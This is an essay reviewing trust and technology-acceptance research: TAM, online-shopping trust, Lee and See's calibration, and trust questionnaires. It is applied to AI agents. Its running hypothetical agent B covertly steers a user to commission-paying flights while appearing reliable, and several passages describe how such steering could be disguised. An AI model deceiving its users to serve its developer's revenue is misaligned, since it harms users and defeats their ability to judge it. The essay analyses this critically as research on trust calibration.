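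Suppose the firm makes agent B compulsory for the woman who books travel. Her manager recommends it, her colleagues are satisfied with it, and it has the same support desk as agent A, so all four determinants are equal for the two agents. Her logged use will be high whatever she thinks of it. The firm pays the extra $1,200, not her. UTAUT2 would not distinguish the agents either, because price value depends on costs that the user knows about. Habit could make matters worse, because after a hundred smooth bookings she may approve the next one without looking at the other flights.

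## Acceptance models with trust added

Neither TAM nor UTAUT has a variable for trust. Researchers began to add one around 2000, when they applied TAM to online shops. A shop's website is software that customers may find useful and easy to use, but it also belongs to a seller whom they never meet and who usually takes their money before sending the goods. *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* (Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, 2003) lists ways such a seller could harm a customer, including charging unfair prices, giving inaccurate information and misusing a credit card.

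### Trust in an online seller

Gefen and colleagues define trust as the expectation that the seller will not take advantage of the customer. Their scale adds predictability to the ability, benevolence and integrity of the 1995 scheme. Customers respond to statements that they know from experience that the seller is honest, cares about customers, is not opportunistic, is predictable and knows its market. Gefen and colleagues excluded trust in technology, arguing that a technology can be capable and reliable but has no integrity or benevolence. Trust in this model therefore means trust in the company behind the website.

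The researchers gave a questionnaire to 400 students at an American business school and kept the answers of the 213 who had bought a book or CD online. Each student rated the last seller they had used, most often Amazon. The researchers chose books and CDs because buying them takes little trust. If trust mattered even there, it would probably matter more for something like a used car. Gefen and Larsen later compared answers from this survey with newspaper text.

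The model has twelve links between beliefs and intention:

| From | To | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that guarantees and other safeguards protect the buyer | Trust | .37 |
| Belief that the site works like other sites of its kind | Trust | .33 |
| Ease of use | Trust | .28 |
| Belief that the seller has nothing to gain by cheating | Trust | .18 |
| Familiarity with the seller | Trust | Not significant |
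| Belief that the site works like other sites of its kind | Ease of use | .47 |
| Familiarity with the seller | Ease of use | .25 |
| Ease of use | Usefulness | .55 |
| Trust | Usefulness | .26 |
| Usefulness | Intention | .40 |
| Trust | Intention | .26 |
| Ease of use | Intention | .25 |

The strengths are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If one customer's trust is one standard deviation higher than another's, and their other beliefs are the same, her intention will tend to be .26 standard deviations higher. Trust also raises intention indirectly by making the site seem more useful, since a good search page is of little use if the book never arrives. This indirect effect is the effect of trust on usefulness (.26) times the effect of usefulness on intention (.40), or about .10. The total effect of trust is therefore about .36, close to the .40 for usefulness.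 Together the beliefs explained 61 per cent of the variation in intention.

The link from ease of use to trust is less obvious. Gefen and colleagues reason that customers take a clear website as a sign that the seller has invested in the relationship, and may suspect that a seller with a needlessly complicated website is hiding something.

Trust also proved to be a separate belief. A model with all eight variables fitted the answers significantly better than any version that merged two of them. In the Thai workshop data, by contrast, one general attitude accounted for most of the answers. But the measure of intention was narrow, with one statement about willingness to use a credit card with the seller and one about willingness to give it personal information. As the researchers acknowledge, Mayer and colleagues would count this willingness as trust, so part of the link from trust to intention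 may come from measuring much the same thing twice.

The average trust score was 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the neutral point of 4, although every respondent had already bought from the seller. Many people evidently shop with companies they do not much trust. Trust seems to matter more to people who have yet to buy. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub's companion study, *Inexperience and experience with online stores*, found that both trust and usefulness influenced repeat customers, while only trust influenced potential customers.

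### When the trusted party is a program

McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, argue that people can trust a technology itself, as when a pilot in bad weather says she trusts the radar. They add that trust in a person is often mainly a belief in skill. Nearly every brain surgeon tries to operate well, so a patient worries about whether this one can. They reason that if a belief in someone's skill can count as trust, so can a belief that a program will do its job.

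They agreed with Gefen and colleagues that a technology has no will or motives of its own. They therefore replaced each belief about a person with one about a machine:

| Belief about a person | Belief about a technology | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Functionality | It has the features the task needs |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | It gives adequate help when needed, for example through a help menu |
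| Integrity | Reliability | It works consistently and without failing |

*Trust in a specific technology* (McKnight, Carter and colleagues, 2011) then presented and tested a set of measures for trust in technology. Researchers still widely use the three beliefs. These beliefs suit an ordinary spreadsheet well, because it adds up a column the same way no matter who profits from the total.

Functionality closely matches competence, but helpfulness and reliability are different qualities from the benevolence and integrity they replace. A help menu isn't evidence that anyone wants to do the user good, and a program can reliably follow bad instructions.

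Suppose the user rates the developers of the two booking agents on the 2003 seller scale. She will give both developers the same scores as long as agent B's commissions stay hidden. If she learns of the commissions, she will presumably stop agreeing that B's developer is honest, is not opportunistic, and has nothing to gain by cheating. Her trust score for the developer will fall, and the model will predict that she uses B less. TAM could represent the discovery only as a loss of usefulness, so the seller model describes her reaction better.

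Even after the discovery, she could accurately give B the same high ratings on the technology scale, because B has every feature she needs, its help pages are good, and it works consistently. So even a fully informed user could not distinguish the agents on this scale, unless she stretched "reliability" to cover loyalty.

Researchers soon had to decide which trust scales to use for which technology, a question *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011) addressed. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, cite a later finding by Lankton and others that scales designed to measure trust in people predict outcomes better when a technology seems more human. This is a good reason to use such scales for chatbots if the aim is prediction. The finding means that people's beliefs about a chatbot's character affect what they do with it, not that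 the chatbot has motives.

### Studies of AI products

Choung and colleagues used both traditions. In late 2020 they surveyed 312 American students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. In their model, trust affects the intention to use an assistant only indirectly, by making the assistant seem more useful and improving the user's attitude to it. The total effect of trust on intention was .32, compared with .46 for usefulness and .63 for ease of use.

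In April 2021, 640 American adults answered a survey about smart technologies in general, which included new trust statements on competence, benevolence and integrity. The statements formed two groups instead of three because answers on benevolence and integrity went together. The researchers called the combined group human-like trust and the competence group functionality trust. The total effect on intention was .36 for human-like trust and .42 for functionality trust.

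The small difference does not show that people care more about skill than about character. Each figure comes from a separate model containing only one kind of trust. People who think a device is capable probably also think well of its character, so each figure may include some of the other's effect. Combining benevolence and integrity into one score also hides any difference between the two. The products were also simpler than today's agents, and a voice assistant that sets a timer has little opportunity to favour anyone.

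Zhao, You and colleagues surveyed 632 people in China for *How Do Consumers Trust and Accept AI Agents?* (2025). They started from the heuristic–systematic model, a psychological theory in which people reach judgments either by weighing information carefully or by relying on simple cues. Trust linked both routes to behaviour. Which route a person took may not matter for forecasting adoption, but it matters a great deal for whether her trust is warranted, because trust based on a familiar brand might not fall if the agent got worse.

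Choung and colleagues warn that their data are correlational and cannot establish that trust causes acceptance. They cite research in which usefulness also affected trust, so that people trusted a system because they found it useful. Experiments can give better evidence of causation because the researcher changes one thing and observes what follows.

Dorsch and Deroy's 2025 paper, *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, reports such an experiment with 478 online participants. Some read guidelines for "trustworthy AI" and others for "reliable AI". All then judged three scenarios involving AI that assists drivers and answered eight questions adapted from the acceptance models.

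Participants who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more strongly that such systems care about people's well-being (p = .003, so a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand if the label had no effect). They also expected the systems to be easier to learn, but the evidence for this was much weaker (p = .048), and one such result among eight questions could easily be chance. The label did not change their intention to use the technology, their view of its competence or their total acceptance score.

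Both groups were given the same technology, so the higher ratings for care cannot have come from anything it did. The additional trust was therefore unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' causal sense. The size of the effect is less certain, because the text about trustworthy AI stated that it should care about ethical norms, and participants may partly have repeated this in their ratings. Participants who thought the systems more caring were also no more willing to use them, which suggests that making a system seem more caring is not enough to get people to use it.

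### Trust in the creator and trust in the system

The seller model measures trust in a company and the technology scale measures trust in a product, but a user of an AI agent deals with both. Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, studied how trust passes from one to the other. In four randomised experiments, they examined whether an AI's creator could steer it, whether its user could steer it, and how autonomous it was.

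People's trust in the AI's creator carried over more strongly to the AI when the creator could steer it, and less strongly when the user could steer it or when the AI was more autonomous. The researchers conclude that work on aligning AI should consider whose goals and values the AI ought to match, and that theories of trust need to include the user, the AI and its creator together.

Much of this pattern is sensible. A company's character is good evidence of how an agent will behave when the company controls what the agent does, and weaker evidence when the user controls it.

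The effect of autonomy is more worrying for agents. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* offers a theory that would explain this effect: the more an AI seems to think and act for itself, the more people base their trust on the AI rather than on its designer, and the less they notice the designer's control. But an agent can carry out a long task without supervision and still follow priorities that its developer set, as agent B does. If users pay less attention to the developer of an agent that seems independent, they may overlook the party that decides whose interests it serves.

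The same theory also predicts an effect in the opposite direction, because people dislike betrayal and expect to feel more betrayed by something that seems to have chosen to harm them. A human name and voice could therefore make an agent seem more caring but still reduce overall trust in it.

### Why more trust always counts as better

These models improve on TAM by including beliefs about honesty and care, but they don't include whether those beliefs are true. *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* notes that trust rests on a belief that may sometimes be irrational. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and argues that people can reasonably rely on a system or reject its outputs only if they assess its actual trustworthiness accurately. The acceptance models include only perceived trustworthiness.

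The direction of the links adds to the problem, because trust is treated as a cause of intention, with a positive coefficient, and intention or use is the final outcome. A rise in trust therefore always improves the predicted result. If a thousand customers begin to trust a dishonest shop, the predicted gain is the same as if they had begun to trust an honest one. The newest work often keeps intention or use as the outcome. For example, *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) draws on 94 articles about agents and proposes a framework for people's intention to use and adopt them.

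Gefen and colleagues expected familiarity to increase trust only in sellers who deserved it, and to reduce trust in those who did not. They could not test this because the sellers in their survey "happened to be trustworthy". Their model is therefore of limited use for understanding dishonest sellers. A test would have required a separate measure of how the sellers behaved.

They also offered sellers practical advice, and found it "quite reassuring" that gaining customers' trust is largely under the seller's control. This is less reassuring for customers, because a fraudulent shop can copy the layout of a well-known one, make its pages easy to use and offer a guarantee it doesn't intend to honour. The model predicts that each of these steps would raise customers' trust. The results describe what makes people trust a seller, whether or not the seller is honest.

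Some of the advice would nevertheless make trust more warranted. Gefen and colleagues also recommend publicized legal action against dishonest sellers and meaningful penalties from consumer protection bodies. Real penalties give sellers a reason to behave well and customers a sound reason to trust them, as does a guarantee that customers can enforce. A measure makes trust more warranted if adopting it would cost a dishonest company more than an honest one.

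A defender of the models could also argue that knowing how people come to trust is useful to both sides. A consumer agency, for example, could use the 2003 results to predict which fake shops will fool people. And not everyone in the field assumes that trust should rise. The INSEAD article says that whether it should depends on the situation, and suggests that where people rely on AI too much, designers reduce trust by changing how much agency the AI appears to have. But that could bring trust closer to the right level without giving users any better grounds for it.

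### Advice for getting agents adopted

Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* with the research firm Science Says in April 2026 (Wharton, 2026). It starts from the premise that agents now work and that the main barriers to adoption are psychological. People doubt that an agent is competent, do not trust it, or do not want to give up control. The guide defines perceived competence as a belief rather than a measure of what the agent can do. Its definition of trust includes the belief that the agent will act in the user's interests.

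There is a serious case for such guidance. Agents can now do many tasks well, and a firm that leaves a good one unused wastes time and makes mistakes the agent would have avoided. Relying on an agent too little is as much a calibration failure as relying on it too much. If staff reject a good agent out of vague unease, helping them overcome that unease benefits them as well as the vendor.

But low trust is not in itself evidence of under-use. *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a survey, sponsored by an automation company, which found that 6 per cent of companies fully trust agents to run their core business processes autonomously. It describes a stark gap between companies' enthusiasm for AI and their confidence in it. Whether 6 per cent is too low depends on how many companies have agents that deserve such trust, which a survey of confidence cannot establish.

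Some of Wharton's recommendations help users judge an agent. Wharton tells developers to state an agent's limitations clearly, show where it fails, and explain its process in detail. It also recommends designing agents to ask for approval, let users pause or reverse their actions, and keep people attentive when the stakes are high. A developer who follows this advice honestly gives users evidence that distinguishes a good agent from a bad one.

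Other recommendations would work just as well for a bad agent. Wharton's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology — It’s Psychology* advises developers to describe the agent as "learning" or "improving", and to use precise figures even where round ones would be easier. It says precise figures make an agent seem more trustworthy because they suggest care and rigour, but they can still be wrong. The guide also says that letting users name their agent can raise adoption by up to 20 per cent, though a name is no evidence of quality. To encourage use, it suggests drawing attention to full inboxes and approaching deadlines, when people have least time to check the agent's work.

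Agent B's developer could follow almost all of this advice and keep its commissions. B could quote every fare to the cent, answer to whatever name the user chose, show her its 95 valid bookings and explain in detail why each flight suits her dates. It could truthfully list among its limitations that it sometimes gets a date wrong. It could even ask her to approve every flight, and she would probably agree, because each is a real flight at the right time. Wharton acknowledges that people have less reason to check an agent's work carefully as the agent becomes more accurate. If the approval screen listed the cheaper flights beside B's choice, she would have a real chance to notice the steering, but the developer's commissions would be at risk.

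## Lee and See's model of trust in automation

In the acceptance models, more trust always predicts more acceptance. Researchers who studied pilots and plant operators also had to consider excessive trust, because operators who trusted a machine too much sometimes had accidents. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with two such accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

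Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had named these failures misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, as when people unknowingly break an assumption the system depends on. Disuse is rejecting automation that could do the job. Lee and See wanted to reduce both, and their first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) describes Lee and See's 2004 review as the most cited work on the subject.

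### From belief to reliance

Earlier researchers had used the word "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Lee and See separated these using Fishbein and Ajzen's theory, which Davis had also used for TAM. They define trust as an attitude, which is shaped by an operator's beliefs about the automation and in turn shapes her intention to rely on it. Reliance is the behaviour that follows.

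The steps are separate because other factors intervene between them. An operator's intention to rely on automation also depends on her workload, the effort of setting it up, the risk she sees, and how well she thinks she could do the job by hand. In one study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The drivers in the familiar city were confident of finding their own way. Even an operator who firmly intends to use the automation may not do so if she has no time to switch it on. A researcher who sees her working by hand therefore can't conclude that she distrusts the automation.

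Reliance also affects later trust. An operator can't watch an automatic pump controller at work unless she lets it control the pump. Two operators may start with almost equal trust, but one switches the controller on, sees it work and trusts it more, while the other keeps to manual control and never learns how good it is. People also check less often on automation they trust highly, so they may miss its occasional failures and trust it even more.

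Trust takes time to change. Lee had earlier worked with Neville Moray on operators of a simulated plant, and they found that a first-order differential equation could describe the changes. The simplest equation of this kind is

dT/dt = (P − T) / τ

Here T is the user's trust, P is the level of trust that the performance she observes would support, and τ, the time constant, sets how slowly T moves towards P. Suppose her trust in an agent is 80 out of 100 when the agent gets worse and P drops to 40. If half the remaining gap closes every ten trips, her trust will be 60 after ten trips, 50 after twenty and 45 after thirty. Lee and Moray's own time-series equation accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance on the automation.

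But P depends on what the user can observe, so her trust in booking agents A and B will follow the same curve no matter how often she travels.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Lee and See draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis, trust on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points above the line represent overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead to disuse.

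A person's trust can match an agent's capability on average and still be wrong for every kind of task. Suppose a user gives an AI travel agent equal numbers of four kinds of task. As a rough measure of her trust, she estimates how many out of 100 it will get right.

| Task | Agent gets right | User expects |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic flights | 98 | 72 |
| Hotels | 90 | 71 |
| Trips with several stops | 60 | 69 |
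| Visa rules | 32 | 68 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

Her trust varies by only 4 points between tasks, although the agent's success varies by 66. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. She will waste time double-checking domestic flights and may arrive at an airport without the visa she needs.

Specificity is how closely her trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Trust with high functional specificity depends on how capable each function is, rather than on the system as a whole. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it changes as the agent's reliability does, for example when an airline's booking system goes down and the agent becomes unreliable. This user seems to have a single opinion of the entire agent, so her functional specificity is low too.

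In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. An acceptance survey that recorded one trust score per user would miss such distinctions. A higher score would predict more use of the agent for both visa advice and flights.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into performance, process and purpose, which they match to ability, integrity and benevolence in the 1995 scheme.

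| Basis of trust | What the information is about | What a user might believe about a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the automation does and has done | It made 95 valid bookings in 100 trips |
| Process | How it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | It searches every airline and ranks flights by price and journey time |
| Purpose | Why its designers made it | They wanted travellers to get the best flight |

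People also infer one kind of information from another. A user who sees good bookings may infer that the method is sound, and then that the designer meant well. Trust tends to be more stable when it has several bases rather than one.

Trust between people often begins with performance and only later becomes faith in the other person's motives. With automation the order can be reversed, because a new user has no record of the system's performance but may have read what it is for. In one experiment, operators who received a written description of the automation's purpose had high trust in that purpose from the start. A developer can therefore easily win early trust with a false description. Agent B's developer could copy the purpose given in the table onto its website word for word.

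Information can affect trust by an analytic, an analogical or an affective route. On the analytic route, a user weighs the evidence, perhaps by comparing ten of an agent's bookings with the other fares on offer. On the analogical route, she judges by category, rule or reputation, and may trust an agent because it comes from a well-known travel company. Gossip also affects trust by the analogical route. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in one experiment a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the delay.

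In the affective route, trust comes from feelings, especially those people have when a machine meets or fails to meet their expectations. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an emotional response, and they think feelings influence analysis more than the reverse.

This helps explain how trust can rise while the system stays the same. In studies Lee and See cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, and a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. Trust gained this way is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the system's trustworthiness did not cause it. Lee and See also warn that a conversational voice could lead people to attribute human qualities to automation and expect it to do things it cannot.

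### Trustworthiness as capability

Lee and See label the horizontal axis of their calibration graph "Automation capability (trustworthiness)", as if the two were the same. Later in the paper, they describe trustworthy automation as automation that "performs efficiently and reliably". This describes a good autopilot reasonably well, but it also fits agent B.

If the axis measures valid bookings, B scores 95 out of 100. A user who expects 95 valid bookings is on the diagonal, so her trust in B counts as calibrated, just like her trust in A. If B's developer halved the number of visible errors, B would move to the right on the graph and a higher level of trust would count as calibrated, although B's steering would not have changed.

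Counting how often each agent chose the best flight would show the difference between them. Lee and See link performance to the operator's goals, and this user's goal is to get the best flight. A chose it 95 times in 100 and B only 65, so trust of 95 is right for A and 30 points too high for B. The graph can therefore show the harm if a researcher uses this measure.

But B can find the best flight as well as A can, so it would be misleading to call the difference one of capability. If B were merely bad at complicated trips, the user could keep it for simple ones. Because B instead favors the airline that pays, a simple trip on that airline's route is no safer than a complicated one. Functional specificity would help only if she knew which airline was paying, and only until the developer signed a contract with another.

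The definition of purpose is also ambiguous. Lee and See first define it as the degree to which people use the automation within the designer's intent. B meets this definition, because its developer intends people to book flights with it. They then connect purpose with benevolence, which includes whether the other party has a motive to lie, and B fails that test. The two meanings seldom conflict in a cockpit, because the maker of the autopilot wants the aircraft to land safely as much as the pilot does.

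Lee and See also write that operators who know the designer's intent will tend to trust the automation to achieve its goals. B achieves its developer's goals, but one of those goals is to collect commissions.

Lee and See saw that purpose was the hardest part of trust between people to apply to machines. Loyalty, benevolence and shared values depend on the intentions of the trusted party, but Lee and See write that "automation lacks intentionality". They therefore looked to the designers' intentions, which the automation embodies.

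### How far purpose can represent alignment

The model's shift from the machine to its designer is also the best argument that it can handle agents. If B embodies its developer's intentions, a user who thinks about B's purpose has to consider whom the developer meant to serve, which is the very thing she is wrong about. The model does not need to treat the agent as having its own motives. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* describes a trust questionnaire by Körber that measures purpose with statements about the developers' intentions.

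Lee and See also foresaw that people would attribute motives to automation as it became more sophisticated and began to speak. They cite a study in which sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures, and suggest that operators of some systems may need to distinguish an enemy's actions from ordinary faults. So they recognised that hostile intentions could make a system less trustworthy, but the hostile party in their example is an outsider, while B's user needs to worry about the company that made B.

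Lucas and colleagues point out that calibration as defined in 2004 applies most directly to trust in competence, and they extend it to purpose and process. In their version, trust in a system's purpose is calibrated when it matches the intentions of the developers and of the employers who adopt the system, and trust in its process when it matches the methods the system uses.

Their example is a factory robot that works beside people. A worker may believe that its designers wanted it to avoid collisions, that its programming reflects this aim, and that it can control its movements well enough to achieve it. Any one of these beliefs can be true while the others are false.

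This version can distinguish the booking agents. The user's trust in B's competence is calibrated, but her trust in its purpose is too high. Lucas and colleagues say that users tend to assume good intentions even when developers created a system for selfish or malicious purposes, which is a reason to expect this kind of error. They recommend some scepticism about developers' intentions.

To calibrate their trust in purpose, users need evidence that a record of valid bookings does not contain, such as the developer's contracts with airlines. Lucas and colleagues mention Apple's slogan "Privacy. That's iPhone" as marketing that could increase trust in Siri's purpose, but advertising is weak evidence because a company that sold its customers' data could use a similar slogan.

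A patient using Manzini and colleagues' forum-trained medical assistant could correctly judge that its developer meant well, and so have calibrated trust in its purpose, but still be harmed. Under the extended model, the fault would lie in process, because the assistant's methods do not carry out the developer's intention.

That is a sensible place for it, though checking a system's process has become harder since 2004. An engineer who writes the rules of a pump controller can reread them if it misbehaves. A language model's developers train it on examples, and what it has learned to pursue is not written down anywhere a user could inspect.

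### Chiou and Lee's revision

Lee later revised the account. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that research on calibration neglected people's relationship with increasingly capable automation, as well as outcomes for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience. They aim to support a continuing process of "trusting" rather than to maximise or even calibrate trust. They suggest that in designing such systems, the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability.

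Li (2023), in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, a doctoral thesis that Lee supervised, explains the four concepts in the new framework:

- **Situation** covers the choices each side faces, the incentives attached to them, and any competing goals.
- **Strategy** is the set of actions open to them.
- **Sequence** is the order and timing of their decisions.
- **Semiotics** is the information they convey to each other.

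The payments to B's developer would belong under "situation", as an incentive that competes with the user's goal. This improves on the calibration graph, which cannot represent them.

Chiou and Lee want responsivity from automation. Chiou has since developed the idea with another researcher, Jessica Lee. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* describes responsivity as the ability to anticipate what would be useful in varied situations and respond accordingly. It contrasts this with supervisory control, in which a person oversees a highly capable machine. Most earlier research was based on supervisory control.

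Their draft criteria for responsivity cover whether the machine has the resources for its task and warns the person in time if it does not, whether it anticipates the person's needs, whether it divides the work clearly, and whether it understands its surroundings. Agent B could do well on all of these. It could remember that the user dislikes early flights, notice a cancelled connection and rebook her before she asked.

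The remaining criterion, prioritisation, requires the machine to put shared goals, such as a military commander's, ahead of the goals of the person it is working with. This makes sense in an army, and also in a firm where the travel budget should come before an employee's preference for business class. But whether a machine meets the criterion depends on who decides which goals are shared. B fails if only the user and her employer can decide, but might pass if its developer can include the developer's revenue among the shared goals.

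The criteria are also unfinished. Chiou and Jessica Lee planned to turn them into a scoring guide and test it with participants.

Li's thesis is a more direct study of conflicting goals. Li argues that trust research has focused on performance and process and neglected purpose, and that researchers should study uncooperative machines as well as unreliable ones.

Li built a space-exploration game for a person and an AI teammate. The first stage concerns trust in the teammate's performance, and the second concerns trust in its purpose. The design draws on games in which players achieve a common goal only if their combined contributions reach a threshold. A player who contributes less saves resources but puts the team's goal at risk.

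The game records how much power the teammate gives to the team, how cooperative participants think it is, and how much they invest in it. Li can therefore compare participants' perceptions of the teammate with its behavior.

### Decisions with no known right answer

Calibration compares trust with how well a system performs, so it requires knowing what good performance would be. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that for many decisions nobody knows this.

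They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct, but it is much less clear whether the hiker made a good decision.

Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems from large-world ones. In a small-world problem, such as a bet on a die, people know the possible outcomes and know or can find out their probabilities. In a large-world problem, people do not fully know the possible outcomes, or even their present situation, and cannot find out. Choosing a path in a storm is closer to a large-world problem.

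They argue that calibration depends on assumptions that suit only small worlds. One is that the system's outputs can be compared with a source of correct answers. Someone can check a map to see which path is shorter, but no one can establish in advance which path will not lead to a head injury.

Calibration also needs a stable standard. People often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI system may change their preferences as it advises them. If it does, their goals are a poor standard for judging the system, because the system helped form them.

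Finally, calibration takes the goals and options as given. Calibrated trust would only have helped the hiker decide whether to delegate the choice to the tool, but the hiker could instead have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker. Benk and Sokol think AI should also help people choose a strategy and work out what their goals are.

Benk and Sokol consider several objections. One is that people naturally judge decisions by their results, and many would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury. They accept that this makes it hard to evaluate how a decision was made instead of how it turned out.

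Another objection is that calibration may need only better mathematics. Guo and colleagues (2024), for example, define reliance with statistical decision theory. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of each outcome and updates beliefs correctly. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only after someone has settled what the decision is about.

Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments on AI advice do not fully specify the decision problem, and that studies without a measure of value should count as descriptive. Benk and Sokol agree with the first point but think the second would exclude the decisions of most interest. They claim only that researchers use calibration where nobody has checked its assumptions, not that trust is irrelevant.

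Lee and See's concept of functional specificity answers part of the criticism. A hiker whose trust had high functional specificity would have trusted the tool about distance but not about safety. The hiker would still have had to realise that shelter mattered, and calibration does not help with that.

The criticism also applies to the booking agents, because "the best flight" may have no fixed meaning. The user may not realize that she would pay $40 to avoid leaving at dawn until she sees a later flight. An agent can also influence her by choosing which flights to show. An auditor could then disagree with her about how many of B's bookings were bad.

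Some bad bookings are still easy to identify. If two tickets differ only in price, the auditor can tell that the more expensive one is worse without knowing all of her preferences. B's developer could make the steering harder to prove by choosing more expensive flights that leave at a slightly more convenient time.

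## The trust questionnaires and what they predict

To judge whether someone trusts an agent too much, researchers need to measure that person's trust, and most use a questionnaire. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. Dozens of these questionnaires exist. Razin and Feigh (2023), in their meta-analysis *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, describe a proliferation of constructs and models, and report that the quality of validation varies widely between questionnaires.

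The most popular trust questionnaire has 12 statements and came out of a project for the US Air Force in the late 1990s. Unlike the acceptance scales for usefulness and ease of use, it includes statements about deception and bad intent, so it looks well suited to an agent that may serve someone other than its user.

### Building a scale from words

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues objected that earlier questionnaires reflected each researcher's own theory of trust. They wanted to start from what people in general mean by the word. The journal version, published in 2000, is better known.

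The researchers began with 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of these were related to trust, and their written descriptions of trust supplied more. The resulting list had 96 words. Then 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some thought about people, some about automated systems, and some about trust in general. For automated systems, the five words closest to trust were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity".

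Finally, 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs, each rating all 435 pairs from "totally different" to "almost the same". Jian and colleagues used cluster analysis to group the words rated as similar, then wrote one statement for each of the 12 groups for automated systems.

| Statement | Counts towards | Some of the words behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | Distrust | Betray, cheat, lie |
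| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | Distrust | Sneaky, steal |
| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | Distrust | Suspicion, mistrust |
| I am wary of the system | Distrust | Beware |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | Distrust | Harm, cruel |
| I am confident in the system | Trust | Confidence, assurance |
| The system provides security | Trust | Security |
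| The system has integrity | Trust | Integrity, honor |
| The system is dependable | Trust | Loyalty, fidelity |
| The system is reliable | Trust | Honesty, promise, love |
| I can trust the system | Trust | Entrust |
| I am familiar with the system | Trust | Familiarity |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single trust score, a researcher reverses the answers to the five distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then averages all 12 answers.

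The questionnaire statements lost some of the moral meaning of the words they were based on. Loyalty was among the words that people most associated with trusting a machine, but the statement based on it is about being dependable, and honesty became part of "reliable". A user who knows that a booking agent takes commissions could still call it dependable and reliable in the everyday sense, because it produces a valid ticket every time.

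The participants in these studies rated words rather than a system they had used. Jian and colleagues therefore called the scale a proposal and recommended testing it by making a system worse and checking whether people then trusted and relied on the system less.

### Statements about deception

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale on current kinds of AI with short written stories. In one study, 270 Americans each read about a self-driving car, an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan, or an airline booking app. The system had integrity in half of the stories and lacked it in the other half.

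The phone assistant in the low-integrity story closely resembles agent B. It lists plans from companies that have paid for a high position, and the best plans are on the second page. The customer, who does not know this, picks the first plan and pays more than she needed to.

Trust in the phone assistant averaged 2.83 in the low-integrity version and 5.09 in the high-integrity version. Trust in the airline app averaged 3.18 and 4.83, and intention to use it was 2.93 and 5.44. People therefore rate a system much lower on this scale when they know it lacks integrity. This is an advantage over the technology scale of McKnight and colleagues, on which a fully informed user could still give agent B top marks.

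But McGrath and colleagues told their participants about the sponsorship, and that the customer did not know about it at the time. The customer herself would remember only that the assistant showed her a list and that she chose the top plan. A parallel study about performance included a similar story, in which the assistant lists the best plans and the customer chooses the first and is happy with it. Trust in that assistant averaged 5.03. A customer who never found out about the sponsorship would probably describe the disloyal assistant the same way and give it similar trust ratings.

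"The system is deceptive" describes the system, but a respondent can only report what she believes. She will disagree with the statement if the system deceives her successfully, and she may agree with it if an honest system has a confusing interface. The answers are good evidence of suspicion, but they are evidence of deception only to the extent that users can detect it.

Even the suspicion is hard to interpret, because the third statement combines suspicion of a system's intent with suspicion of its output. Someone who thinks a tax program is rigged and someone who thinks it makes arithmetic errors could both answer 6.

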